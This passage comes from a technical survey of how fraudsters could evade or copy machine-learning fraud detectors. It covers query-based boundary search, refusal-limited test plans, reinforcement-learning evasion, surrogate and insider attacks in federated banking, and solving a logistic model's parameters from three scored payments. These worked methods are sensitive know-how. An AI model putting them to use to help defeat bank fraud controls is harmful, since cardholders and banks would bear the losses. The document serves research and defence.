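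Yes-or-no features are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete. The attacker can avoid this problem by starting with the accepted input and undoing every unnecessary change, then replacing pairs of changes with a single different change where possible. If all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, the result needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

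Lowd and Meek tried this second method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker sent messages to a test account and saw which ones got through. The median attack changed at most 17% more words than necessary, and the worst changed 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a feature that flipped the decision (16.3% for one filter and 27.6% for the other). A card thief would have to make a payment for each query, so 9,000 queries may be less practical for a thief than for a spammer.

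### Evasion without recovering the boundary

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose flagged region or accepted region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not a ring. Many anomaly detectors qualify because they learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever falls outside it. For example, a detector that draws a sphere around normal payments has a convex accepted region. The results usually don't cover tree ensembles, one of the most common kinds of fraud model, because their accepted region can consist of many separate boxes.

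The easier case is a convex flagged region. All the changes that cost C or less form a diamond around the ideal payment, and each corner of the diamond spends the whole of C on raising or lowering one feature. With D features there are 2D corners. If the classifier flags every corner, it must also flag everything between them, so no accepted payment costs C or less. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has a payment that passes at a cost of C. Either way, the attacker knows whether to try a higher or a lower cost next. The number of rounds is

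L = log₂( log₂(G) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up

where G is the ratio between the highest and lowest costs that are possible at the start, and ε is how far above the minimum the attacker is willing to end up. (This ε has nothing to do with the privacy budget.) With 20 features, a starting ratio of 1,024 and an ε of 10%, L is 7, so the attacker needs at most 2 × 20 × 7 = 280 queries. Nelson and colleagues also gave a faster version, whose queries grow with L + √L × D instead of L × D. They proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L.

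The method is less suitable for someone with few cards. Each round stops at the first accepted corner, so the classifier would accept at most seven of the 280 queries and flag the rest.

If the accepted region is convex, as with most anomaly detectors, the accepted payment closest to the attacker's ideal may lie between the corners, so checking the corners is not enough. Nelson and colleagues used a random walk inside the accepted region to estimate its centre. The attacker discards the part of the region on the far side of that centre from the ideal payment, then repeats the process with the rest. The number of queries grows roughly with D⁵, where D is the number of features. For 20 features, that is 3.2 million before constant and logarithmic factors. Although this growth is polynomial, the attack needs far more queries than anyone could make with real payments.

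The results also depend on how the attacker measures cost:

| Cost measure | Flagged region convex | Accepted region convex |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the prices of all changes | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Straight-line distance | Exponential | Polynomial |

The exponential entry comes from a lower bound that holds for every possible method. To get within ε of the minimum straight-line distance, an attacker needs in the worst case at least

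α^((D − 2)/2) queries, with α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

For 20 features and an ε of 10%, this bound is about seven million, compared with 280 when costs add up. It gives the bank little protection against a fraudster who pays separately for a card, an email address and a device, because those costs add up.

Neither method maps the model's whole decision boundary. An evader needs only one transaction that the model accepts and that differs little from the intended fraud, while mapping a convex region generally takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Copying the whole model is a separate goal with its own methods.

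Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values to a classifier that stays the same throughout. The search can leave out features the attacker cannot change. But real attackers must submit real objects, may not know all the features, and may get unreliable answers. With payments, aggregated features are the main difficulty, because the fraudster usually cannot see them and each test may change them.

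### Why counting queries misleads

Suppose a bank's detector refuses payments of a certain kind if they are at least T, a whole-dollar amount, and the fraudster knows only that T is between $1 and $1,024. The fraudster can find T by binary search, starting with a payment of $512. If the bank refuses it, the fraudster tries $256 next, and if the bank accepts it, $768. Each answer halves the possibilities, so ten payments are enough. The bank refuses all ten if T is $1, and five on average if every value of T is equally likely.

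A fraudster who is limited to one refusal has to start at $1 and go up a dollar at a time, which takes up to 1,023 payments. If the step were larger, a refusal could leave several possible values of T and no way to tell which is correct.

A fraudster who can risk two refusals can take larger steps. The best plan starts at $45. If the bank refuses, T is at most $45, and the fraudster tries each amount from $1 upward until the second refusal, which takes at most 44 more payments. If the bank accepts, the fraudster goes up by $44 to $89, then by $43 to $132, and so on. The steps shrink because each accepted payment leaves one fewer for the final dollar-by-dollar search, which keeps the total to at most 45 payments.

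In general, n payments with at most r refusals can tell apart

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, r)

values of T, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r payments out of n. The table uses this formula. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that every test costs the fraudster 10 cents and every refusal costs another $20 for a lost card.

| Refusals the fraudster can afford | Payments needed in the worst case | Worst-case cost |
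|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | $122.30 |
| 2 | 45 | $44.50 |
| 3 | 19 | $61.90 |
| 5 | 11 | $101.10 |
| 10 | 10 | $201.00 |

Binary search uses the fewest payments but costs the most. Adding one payment cuts the worst-case number of refusals from ten to five. At these prices, the cheapest plan uses 45 payments and has at most two refusals. If each test cost a dollar instead, the plan with at most three refusals would be cheaper, at $79 compared with $85 for the two-refusal plan.

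Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed this way of measuring attacks on security systems:

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

The eggs in the title refer to a well-known puzzle in which the solver must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall, without breaking more than a given number of eggs. A flagged query corresponds to a broken egg.

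### Attacks that use fewer flagged queries

Debenedetti and colleagues applied this measure to decision-based attacks, which are evasion methods for adversaries who can see only a model's output labels. Researchers have developed these attacks mostly on images. The attacker typically picks a direction in which to change the image and measures how large the change must be before the classifier's decision flips. They then try slightly different directions to find one that needs a smaller change, and repeat until the change is small. The earliest of these attacks needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later ones needed ten to a thousand times fewer.

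Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of the later attacks against an image classifier, and at least half of each attack's queries were still flagged. They counted a query as flagged if the classifier still recognised the image as its original class. One attack, RayS, needed a median of 328 queries, 244 of them flagged. Another, OPT, needed 9,731, of which 4,975 were flagged. Binary search explains part of this, because about half of its queries land on the flagged side of the boundary. Attacks that try small random changes near the boundary have the same problem.

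The researchers replaced binary search with a step-by-step search that starts on the accepted side, as in the one-refusal plan above. This reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, with the largest reduction for OPT, from 4,975 to 686. However, it required many more accepted queries. For the attacks that measured changes by straight-line distance, the total rose by a factor of roughly 350 to 1,400. For RayS, which limits the change to each pixel, accepted queries rose by a factor of only 2.1 to 3.4. A two-stage version of RayS, like the two-refusal plan, reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 compared with the original and made slightly fewer accepted ones, partly because it stopped each search once it had made enough progress.

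An attacker can go too far in avoiding flags. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) points out that one of these stealthy attacks makes about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. On the social network X, an account can post 2,400 times a day, and the paper assumes it loses access after ten violations. The 100 flagged posts would use up ten accounts, while the million accepted posts would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account each time one reached its daily limit.

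Their framework works for any ratio between the cost of a flagged query and that of an accepted one. It makes two changes to existing attacks:

- **An uneven search:** if a flagged query costs three times as much as an accepted one, the search tests a quarter of the way into the remaining range instead of halfway. In the threshold example, the first test would be $256 instead of $512. At a ratio of one this is ordinary binary search, and as the ratio grows it approaches the step-by-step search. At a ratio of 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much.
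- **Off-centre sampling:** when the attack tries random small changes to find a better direction, it does so from a point slightly inside the accepted region. Fewer tries are flagged, and the attack gives each of those more weight when it works out the direction.

Salmani and colleagues tested four attacks on 500 images. For the same total cost, the second change made the alteration about 40% smaller when flagged queries cost 100 or 1,000 times as much as accepted ones, but the gains were small at ratios of two and five. Their attacks also beat Debenedetti and colleagues' earlier stealthy attack when accepted queries were free, the situation it was designed for.

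All these attacks still produce enough flagged queries to raise an alarm. The stealthy version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries per image on the three research classifiers. On a commercial detector of sexual images, it needed 79, compared with 172 for the original. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, an attacker would need 12 accounts to make 79 flagged queries and 25 to make 172. A bank is likely to react sooner than a social network, perhaps after a single refused transaction. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that attacks based on straight-line distance may not be worthwhile against real systems.

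The image results probably overstate how many tests a fraudster would need. An image attack has to adjust thousands of pixels by amounts too small to notice, while a fraudster has only a few features of a payment to change and can change them as much as the purchase allows. The amount example needed only two refusals, but it assumed that the bank would apply the same limit to every card the fraudster used. If the limit depends on each card's history, the fraudster has to look for a pattern that works across cards without seeing how their histories differ.

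### When every test is a fraud

Each test of a payment system is itself an attempted fraud, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can try thousands of versions and use only the best. If the payment passes, the fraudster gains, and if it fails, they may lose the card. The fraudster must therefore balance exploration (trying new kinds of payment to learn what passes) against exploitation (repeating what has already worked). Cards are limited and the bank may retrain its model at any time, so what the fraudster learns late may be of little use.

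*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed around this problem, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper divides the features of a payment into three groups: those the fraudster controls, such as the amount; those the fraudster can see but not change, such as details of the card; and those the fraudster doesn't know, such as the card's recent history. Earlier attacks on fraud detectors had assumed that malware on the victim's device revealed that history. Getting malware onto the device is much harder than stealing a card number, and it does not reveal the history of the shop's terminal.

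The attack repeats a loop, with a new payment each time:

1. A small neural network takes in the features that the fraudster can see.
2. It produces a bell-shaped probability distribution over the features that the fraudster controls. The distribution includes the links between them, since a large amount may be normal in a luxury shop and suspicious elsewhere.
3. The program draws one set of values from that distribution and submits the payment.
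4. The reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if it refuses.
5. A standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the network to make rewarded choices more likely. It limits the size of each adjustment, so that a few lucky payments don't change the strategy too much.

The network starts with no transaction data. Its choices are poor at first and should improve as it receives rewards. Lunghi and colleagues measured success as the share of all attempts so far that had passed, so early failures lower the attack's success rate.

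They compared it with a simpler method called mimicry. A mimicry attacker fits a statistical distribution to a sample of 1,000 genuine payments and draws the features they can control from that distribution, hoping to look like an ordinary customer. The method never learns from refusals. Giving the attacker the whole training set instead of 1,000 payments made almost no difference.

Each target combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule that blocked any payment with a feature in the most extreme 10% of training values. One dataset came from the Fraud Detection Handbook's transaction simulator, and another was the two-day card dataset. The table gives the percentage of attempted frauds that passed. The last column shows the best of several versions of mimicry.

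| Data and what the attacker controls | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated; every feature | Random forest | 15 | 37 | 75 | 86 |
| Simulated; every feature | Neural network | 72 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Simulated; all but the aggregated features, which are unknown | Random forest | 24 | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| Simulated; all but the aggregated features, which are unknown | Neural network | 80 | 93 | 97 | 33 |
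| Two-day card data; a quarter of the features | Random forest | 46 | 57 | 64 | 34 |
| Two-day card data; a quarter of the features | Neural network | 88 | 94 | 96 | 26 |

In the last two rows, the attacker could see another quarter of the features and did not know the remaining half.

The simulated case with unknown aggregated features is the closest to an ordinary card thief's position. The attack quickly succeeded against the neural network, with a success rate of 80% over the first 300 attempts and 97% over all 4,000. That means about 60 refusals in the first 300 attempts and only about 60 more in the next 3,700. Against the random forest, the attack ended with a success rate of 28%, two points better than mimicry, and about 2,880 refusals. The forest had a recall of 0.82 on the ordinary frauds in its test data, so it already missed 18% of them. The network's recall was 0.81, so the detectors'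 accuracy on ordinary fraud did not predict how differently they would perform against the attack.

The gap between neural networks and random forests was even wider on artificial data with well-separated classes. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the features, the attack succeeded in 84% to 96% of attempts against neural networks and 1% to 7% against random forests. Mimicry did better than the learning attack when the attacker controlled every feature and the classes were clearly separated, but a real fraudster is never in that position.

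Kantchelian and colleagues found tree ensembles the easiest models to evade when the attacker knows the parameters. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different data and allowed different changes to the inputs. But a random forest that resists blind testing by outsiders may lose much of that advantage against insiders once a consortium gives every member a copy.

Several features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to real systems, and one of them probably makes the attack look weaker than it is. Lunghi and colleagues used balanced data, with as many frauds as genuine payments. On the simulated data, the random forest had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.82, so it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. No bank could tolerate so many false alarms, and a bank that raised its threshold to avoid them would let more frauds through, including the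 attacker's.

Other simplifications favour the attacker. The detector never changed during the 4,000 attempts, although banks update their models as fraud patterns shift. There was no limit on how often the attacker could try, the attacker got each answer immediately, and no payment altered the aggregated features of the next. The attack did not handle categories such as card type. In the two-day card data, the published features are mathematical mixtures of the original ones, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control, though no fraudster could set such a feature directly. Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is not ready for use against a real system and is intended for testing defences. They are also studying a defence that trains the detector to rely more on features the attacker can't control or see. The random forest's results suggest this could work, but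 the neural network also had those features and evidently did not rely on them enough.

### Card testing in practice

Criminals already send payment systems large numbers of tests, but mostly to find card details that work. American Banker's *Visa threat report highlights NFC relay attack* describes enumeration attacks, in which software guesses card numbers, security codes and expiry dates. In card testing, fraudsters run stolen or generated numbers through a real checkout, often for a dollar or less. An approval shows that a card is live, and fraudsters discard declined cards, according to *Card testing*, a page by Fingerprint, which sells tools for detecting the practice. Automated tools can make thousands of attempts a minute.

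A $1 payment that passes reveals little about whether a $900 payment would. Refusals are also hard to interpret, because the card may be dead, a fixed rule may have blocked the payment, or the fraud model may have flagged it. An attacker who wanted to learn the model's boundary would first have to identify the live cards, and Digital Transactions (2026) describes enumeration as a reconnaissance stage. The figures that card networks publish measure this stage, not how often anyone tries to learn a fraud model's boundary.

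Visa said in its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) that it had blocked 13% more unique enumeration attacks over the previous six months. Losses fell by 16% between July and December 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, according to Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud*. Visa's explanation is better blocking. The figures are consistent with that, but the company has an interest in this explanation, and the percentages were published without the underlying counts. American Banker reported that Visa had disrupted enumeration attacks worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the second half of 2024. In the same period, Visa blocked 134.3 million presumed fraudulent transactions of all kinds.

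Blocking suspected tests may also stop genuine payments that look like them. Visa said in the spring 2025 edition of its *Biannual Threats Report* that it reviews the likely effect on legitimate activity before it blocks anything.

Criminals may wait a long time between testing a card and using it. Visa's autumn 2025 *Biannual Threats Report* covers card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces, BidenCash and B1ack's Stash. Visa linked between 85% and 93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Knowledge of a fraud model would go out of date sooner, because a bank may replace its model several times during the years that a card number can stay valid.

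Some attackers would have plenty of cards for testing. TechRadar's *Thousands of Visa and Mastercard payment cards and CVVs stolen after hackers* describes an exposed server that the security firm SOCRadar reported in late November 2026. It held 737,793 card numbers, of which 400,250 were still valid and 184,965 came with security codes. The thieves had used AI tools to find weaknesses in payment companies, at an average cost of about $3 per target. The longest run in the FRAUD-RLA experiments, 4,000 attempts, would use up about 1% of the valid cards even if the bank blocked the card after every attempt. For a group with that many cards, the tighter limit is how many tests it can make before the bank notices the pattern or updates the model.

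## Evading a fraud model through a similar one

A fraudster who can risk only a few refused payments can practise on another model first. An input crafted to evade one model often evades another, an effect known as transfer. The fraudster trains or obtains a stand-in for the bank's model, called a surrogate model, searches in private for payments that it accepts, and submits only those to the bank.

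### Why evasions carry over

Two models trained on similar records see the same patterns of fraud, so they tend to rely on the same features and put their decision boundaries in similar places. Suppose a fraudster has this surrogate for the three-feature model from the earlier sections:

surrogate score = 0.0035 × amount + 1.0 × foreign address + 0.9 × recent purchases

Both models refuse payments that score 3 or more. The $400 payment with a foreign address and one recent purchase scores 3.3 on the surrogate and 3.6 on the bank's model. Cutting the amount to $310 brings the surrogate's score just under 3, but the bank's model still scores the payment 3.24 and refuses it. Cutting it to $200 lowers the surrogate's score to 2.6 and the bank's to 2.8, so the payment passes. All three of the surrogate's weights are wrong, but they correctly show which changes lower the bank's score. With the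 real parameters, the fraudster could have taken almost $250, so the surrogate's errors cost about $50.

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) also warns that inputs that barely evade the surrogate may rarely evade the true classifier. An attacker with a surrogate therefore does better to keep lowering the surrogate's score up to the limit on changes than to stop once the score crosses the threshold.

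### The attack and its main obstacle

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, set out an early version of the attack. For a payment, the steps are:

1. Collect labelled transactions like those the bank trained its model on.
2. Train a surrogate on them, guessing the bank's features and type of model if necessary.
3. Search the surrogate for an altered payment with a low score, using the methods for a model with known parameters. The bank sees none of these attempts.
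4. Submit the altered payment to the bank.

The surrogate can be a different type of model from the target. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested attacks on language models that classify network traffic. Attacks crafted on logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and attacks crafted on XGBoost 50.1%.

The first step is the difficult one because, as Lunghi and colleagues note, the training data of fraud detectors is generally not available online. The labels are especially hard to get, because a bank learns them from its investigators and cardholders. The two-day card dataset can't replace this data, because a surrogate trained on its mixed features couldn't take an ordinary payment as input. An attacker who can query the target may use its outputs as labels, as Nassiri and colleagues did with their targets'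 output probabilities, but a thief at a checkout doesn't see these probabilities.

*FRAUDability* (2023) assumes an attacker who knows the detector's features and the kind of algorithm it uses, but not its parameters or training data. The attacker uses the surrogate to choose victims whom the detector protects poorly. Training the surrogate still requires a set of transactions.

A shared model removes this obstacle, because anyone who obtains a consortium's model has a surrogate already trained on several banks' fraud data. That surrogate may still help them evade a member's modified version of the model, or the model of an outside bank with similar customers.

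### An early test on bank data

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested surrogate attacks using real online bank transfers. The researchers had two datasets from one banking group, with about 549,000 transfers from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. Both contained only genuine transfers, so the researchers worked with the bank's experts to add artificial frauds, which made up about 1% of the data. They trained six detectors on the later dataset and set each to flag the most suspicious 1% of transfers, roughly the share the bank's staff could inspect.

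The study compared four levels of knowledge:

- **Old data:** the attacker knows nothing about the detector but has the 2012–13 transfers.
- **Training data:** the attacker has the records that the detector learned from, but not its features or algorithm.
- **Features:** the attacker knows how the detector computes its aggregated features, but has only the old data.
- **Everything:** the attacker has an exact copy of the detector.

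At the first three levels, the surrogate was a random forest. At every level, the attacker could make transfers from the victim's account and see at least a month of the victim's past transfers, for example through malware on the victim's device.

The attacker needs the victim's history to compute the aggregated features. A gradient method changes these features directly and might produce an impossible record, such as one with no transfers in the last hour but €500 sent in that hour. In the attack by Carminati and colleagues, the attacker instead chooses an amount and a time, computes the aggregated features from the victim's history, and scores the result with the surrogate. If the surrogate flags the transfer, the attacker tries another.

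An aggregated feature changes when a past transfer enters or leaves its time window, so the attacker's algorithm tests only the moments just after these events instead of every second of the month. With 18 past transfers, the monthly average, and windows of one hour, one day, seven days and thirty days, there are at most 90 such moments.

The table covers the most profitable of three plans the researchers tried for stealing money, in which the attacker attempts five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 accounts. "Missed" is the share of submitted frauds that the detector accepted, and "noticed" is the share of victims for whom it flagged at least one fraud.

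| Attacker's knowledge | Random forest: missed | Noticed | Stolen | Neural network: missed | Noticed | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 62% | 68% | €8.1m | 88% | 22% | €14.0m |
| Training data | 59% | 66% | €6.3m | 87% | 24% | €11.6m |
| Features | 65% | 66% | €8.3m | 93% | 17% | €14.6m |
| Everything | 100% | 0% | €7.7m | 100% | 0% | €18.2m |

An attacker with old data did about as well as one with the detector's own training records or its list of features. The bank never noticed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, but that attacker did not always steal more. The copied random forest rejected about two-thirds of the planned frauds before the attacker submitted them, whereas the surrogate trained on old data rejected only 30%. The fully informed attacker therefore stole slightly less from the bank that used the random forest.

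The type of detector mattered more. Logistic regression missed 98% to 100% of the frauds at every level of knowledge, but it had caught only 46% of the ordinary artificial frauds in validation, so the detector's weakness explains much of the attack's success against it. The random forest had caught 96% of those ordinary frauds but missed about 60% of the frauds that had passed a surrogate. Carminati and colleagues doubt that criminals would find the attack worthwhile against a random forest, given the chance of being noticed.

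They also tested gradient attacks for an insider who could write aggregated features directly into the bank's system. Two of the three methods fooled a neural network about 98% and 99% of the time, but only 16% of the altered records also fooled a random forest trained on the same data. An attack that fools a surrogate may therefore not fool the target, even when both were trained on the same data.

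Both datasets came from the same bank, so the study could not show whether one bank's data would help against another. The detectors also did not change during the attack. In a later study by some of the same researchers, *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), the bank retrained its detector regularly, and frauds it had accepted entered the training data as genuine transfers. This let the attacker steal larger sums over time. With partial or no knowledge of the detector, the attacks were detected 55% to 91% of the time, but they lasted up to a couple of months on average and took between €41,995 and €388,342.

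Paladini and colleagues' defence is a form of adversarial training. The bank alters random genuine transfers to imitate careful frauds, finds the ones its detector misses, and adds them to the training data labelled as fraud. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the theft completely and otherwise usually cut the sum stolen by 32% to 96%. Against an attacker who knew everything, including the defence, it cut the sum by 18% to 84%. One detector, which learns partly from analysts' feedback, improved less and sometimes got worse. False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, and a bank with a fixed number of investigators may not be able to handle an increase near the top of that range.

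### How success varies between models

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher transfer rate, using the two-day card dataset. It trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the same 80% of the data, then attacked the logistic regression with the fast gradient sign method, a single step of projected gradient descent that moves every feature by the same amount. With a step of 2.2, the logistic regression's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56, and larger steps did not lower it further. Of the 36 altered frauds that now passed the logistic regression, 34 also passed the random forest, a transfer rate of 94%. Before the attack, the forest had caught 95% of the frauds.

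The 94% figure is weak evidence of what a fraudster could do. Of the 30 features, 28 are mixtures that no customer can set directly. In the example Fok and colleagues print, the attack changes the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time by 2.2 seconds, so almost all of its effect probably comes from the mixtures. The surrogate and the target were also trained on the same data, which an outsider would not have. The 94% is calculated from only the 36 frauds that had already evaded the logistic regression, roughly a third of the frauds in the test set.

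Djilani and colleagues made a broader comparison, using attacks that obey the rules for valid records. They crafted attacks on each of nine models and tried them on the other eight. For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of bad loans in the Lending Club data that the target still flagged. A lower percentage means a more successful attack.

| Model the attack was crafted on | Target: random forest | Target: XGBoost | Target: STG |
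|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 |
| The target itself | 27.5 | 10.3 | 52.6 |
| VIME (neural network) | 6.5 | 10.2 | 62.1 |
| XGBoost | 39.2 | – | 63.8 |
| Random forest | – | 42.1 | 63.8 |
| STG (neural network) | 55.4 | 58.5 | – |

Attacks crafted on VIME were far better at fooling the random forest than attacks crafted on the forest itself, probably because VIME is a neural network with a gradient to follow, while the direct attack on the forest relied on a slower search. Keeping a tree ensemble's parameters secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker can train a good neural network on similar loans. STG resisted attacks from every source and was a poor surrogate.

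The pattern did not hold on a dataset of phishing web addresses, where the random forest still caught 80.5% of phishing addresses under attacks crafted on VIME, compared with 48.3% under the direct attack. A bank cannot infer from one dataset how well attacks will transfer on another.

Djilani and colleagues also asked how much of the target's data an attacker needs. Tabular foundation models make convenient surrogates because they need no further training. On the loans, attackers did better when their surrogate used a different sample from the same data than when it used the target's exact examples, but on the phishing addresses the exact examples helped. A consortium member's own records might therefore be enough to build a surrogate for another member's model if the banks have similar customers.

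### When the attacker is a member

Members of a federation usually don't need to train a surrogate model. Federated averaging gives every member the same model, so an evasion that works on one member's copy works on all of them. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* that federations of businesses typically have only a few participants, each with substantial computing power and technical skill. A dishonest employee at one bank could use its copy to prepare frauds against the other banks, which would see nothing unusual during training.

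Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) measured this threat in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They divided each of three datasets among 40 clients. The datasets contained small photographs of objects, photographs of celebrities, and news articles labelled real or fake. Each client crafted attacks on its own model and tried them on every other client. For comparison, an outside attacker used a separate model trained by federated averaging from a different random starting point. This is a strong outsider, since few criminals could train a model in the same way.

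The table shows the percentage of object photographs that the clients classified correctly.

| Training method | No attack | Attack by an outsider | Attack by a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Federated averaging with adversarial training | 80 | 77 | 30 |
| Each client alone | 38 | 38 | 33 |
| Personalised models | 76 | 21 | 13 |
| Personalised models with adversarial training | 66 | 62 | 48 |

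Adversarial training stopped nearly all of the outsider's attacks but far fewer of the members'. It changes which alterations fool the model, so alterations crafted on a separate model usually fail. A member has the hardened model and can search it for remaining weaknesses. The gap was wider on the news articles, where the hardened model's accuracy was 61% against outsiders and 0% against members. A consortium that tests its defences only with outside attackers could badly overestimate its protection from its own members.

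These percentages come from images and text and may not carry over to payments, where an attacker has far less freedom. The text attacks changed the numbers that represent an article instead of its words, so nobody had to write the altered article. But members have the advantage mainly because they hold the victim's exact model, and that reason applies to any data.

### Keeping part of the model private

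A bank can make its model differ from the other members' copies by adapting it to its own records. Kim and colleagues' personalised method trains three shared models, and each client combines their outputs with its own weights:

prediction = π₁h₁(x) + π₂h₂(x) + π₃h₃(x)

Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the shared models, and π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the client's weights, which reflect its own data. Another member knows the three models but not the victim's weights. Combining these personalised models with adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by a member from 30% to 48%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 14 points. On the other two datasets the personalised models were at least as accurate as the single shared one, so the loss depends on how much the clients' data differ.

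Three clients who pooled their attacks did better against personalised models, but adversarial training largely removed that advantage. Clients can also adapt the finished joint model more simply, by continuing to train it on their own data. The longer they did this, the better they resisted one another's attacks, but accuracy eventually fell because the models became too specialised. A bank that tunes the joint model heavily on its own records therefore risks losing the ability to detect types of fraud learned from other banks. That ability gave the joint model much of its advantage in the NVIDIA FLARE simulation.

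Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, give a mathematical reason why adaptation might help. Under standard assumptions, they show that

|loss of A on x′ − loss of V on x′| ≤ L × ‖w_A − w_V‖

where x′ is the altered input, A the attacker's model, V the victim's, w_A and w_V their parameters, and L a constant. If the two models are close, an input that badly misleads one must mislead the other almost as much. But the formula sets only an upper limit, so models that are far apart may still make the same mistake.

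In their experiments, also on images, attacks succeeded less often as the models' parameters grew more different. Yet when the clients' data differed substantially, undefended models still classified fewer than 1% of the altered images correctly. Adversarial training also worked less well with such data. In one comparison, accuracy under attack was 48%, compared with 82% when all clients had similar data. Differences between banks' data could therefore weaken a joint defence while doing little to stop attacks from transferring between their models.

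The other option is to add private features. Suppose a bank adds 0.9 to the shared three-feature model's score if the customer has never used the device. An insider at another bank prepares a $240 payment with a foreign address and one recent purchase, which scores 2.96 on the shared model but 3.86 at the victim's bank. The insider would have to cut the amount to under $25 to pass, but cannot work this out from the shared parameters. However, payments from genuine customers with new phones also gain 0.9, so the bank gets more false alarms unless it raises its threshold, and a higher threshold lets through more fraud from familiar devices. Malware that makes payments from the victim's own device would avoid the extra 0.9.

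Evidence from transactions suggests that secrecy has to cover the data used to compute a feature. Carminati and colleagues' attackers did well without knowing which aggregated features the detector used, because they could compute similar ones from the victim's history. In the FRAUD-RLA experiments, where the attacker could not see that history, a random forest resisted evasion much better, but a neural network did not.

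Keeping features private can also create a new weakness if the members make decisions jointly. In vertical federated learning, each member holds different information about the same customers, and the model combines their contributions to score a payment. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes work by Pang and colleagues in which one participant crafts inputs that dominate the joint result. A dishonest partner could therefore outweigh a bank's contribution even if the bank keeps its features secret.

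## Copying a fraud model from its answers

An attacker who has no surrogate model can make one by submitting many inputs to the target, recording the scores or decisions it returns, and building a model that reproduces them. This technique, called model extraction, gives an attacker who sees only scores, or even only labels, something close to white-box access. They can then search for evasions in private.

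### An accurate copy and a faithful copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two aims in copying a model, accuracy and fidelity. Someone who wants to stop paying for a scoring service, or to sell a rival one, needs a copy that detects fraud as accurately as the original. Someone planning to evade the original needs fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same answers, including the wrong ones. If a bank's model wrongly approves most frauds at petrol stations, for example, a copy that caught them would be more accurate, but a fraudster searching it would not find that weakness.

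Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the target make the same decision, so it depends on which inputs one compares. If a bank refuses one payment in 1,000, a copy that approves everything has a fidelity of 99.9% on ordinary payments but is useless for planning a fraud. The fraudster needs the copy to match the target near their own transactions, such as $200 to $1,000 purchases of electronics on stolen cards. They can ignore the rest of the model, which makes the task much easier. Jagielski and colleagues proved that copying an entire model can take impractically many queries. Some two-layer networks respond only to a tiny region of inputs, and if that region depends on k features with p possible values each, finding it can take about pᵏ queries, which is over four billion for four features of 256 values.

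Even with a high-fidelity copy, a fraudster also cannot be sure how the bank's model will treat any single payment. If the copy agrees with the model on 98% of payments, the next payment could still be among the other 2%. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) examined sets of copies that matched a target about equally well, and found that they could still differ considerably in other ways, such as how fairly they treated different groups of people.

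### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is the easiest model to copy. It adds up one contribution per feature and squeezes the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1. Here is a model with two features:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = 0.004 × amount + 0.8 × recent purchases − 3

The bank refuses payments that score 0.5 or more, which means that z is at least 0. An attacker who knows the type of model but none of its three numbers submits three payments and converts each score back with z = ln(score / (1 − score)):

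| Amount | Recent purchases | Score returned | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 0.069 | −2.6 |
| $600 | 0 | 0.354 | −0.6 |
| $100 | 1 | 0.142 | −1.8 |

The first two payments differed by $500 and their z values by 2, so each dollar adds 0.004 to z. One recent purchase adds 0.8. The $100 payment's amount contributed 0.4 to its z of −2.6, so the constant is −3. The attacker now has the whole model and can calculate that the limit is $750 with no recent purchases and $550 with one.

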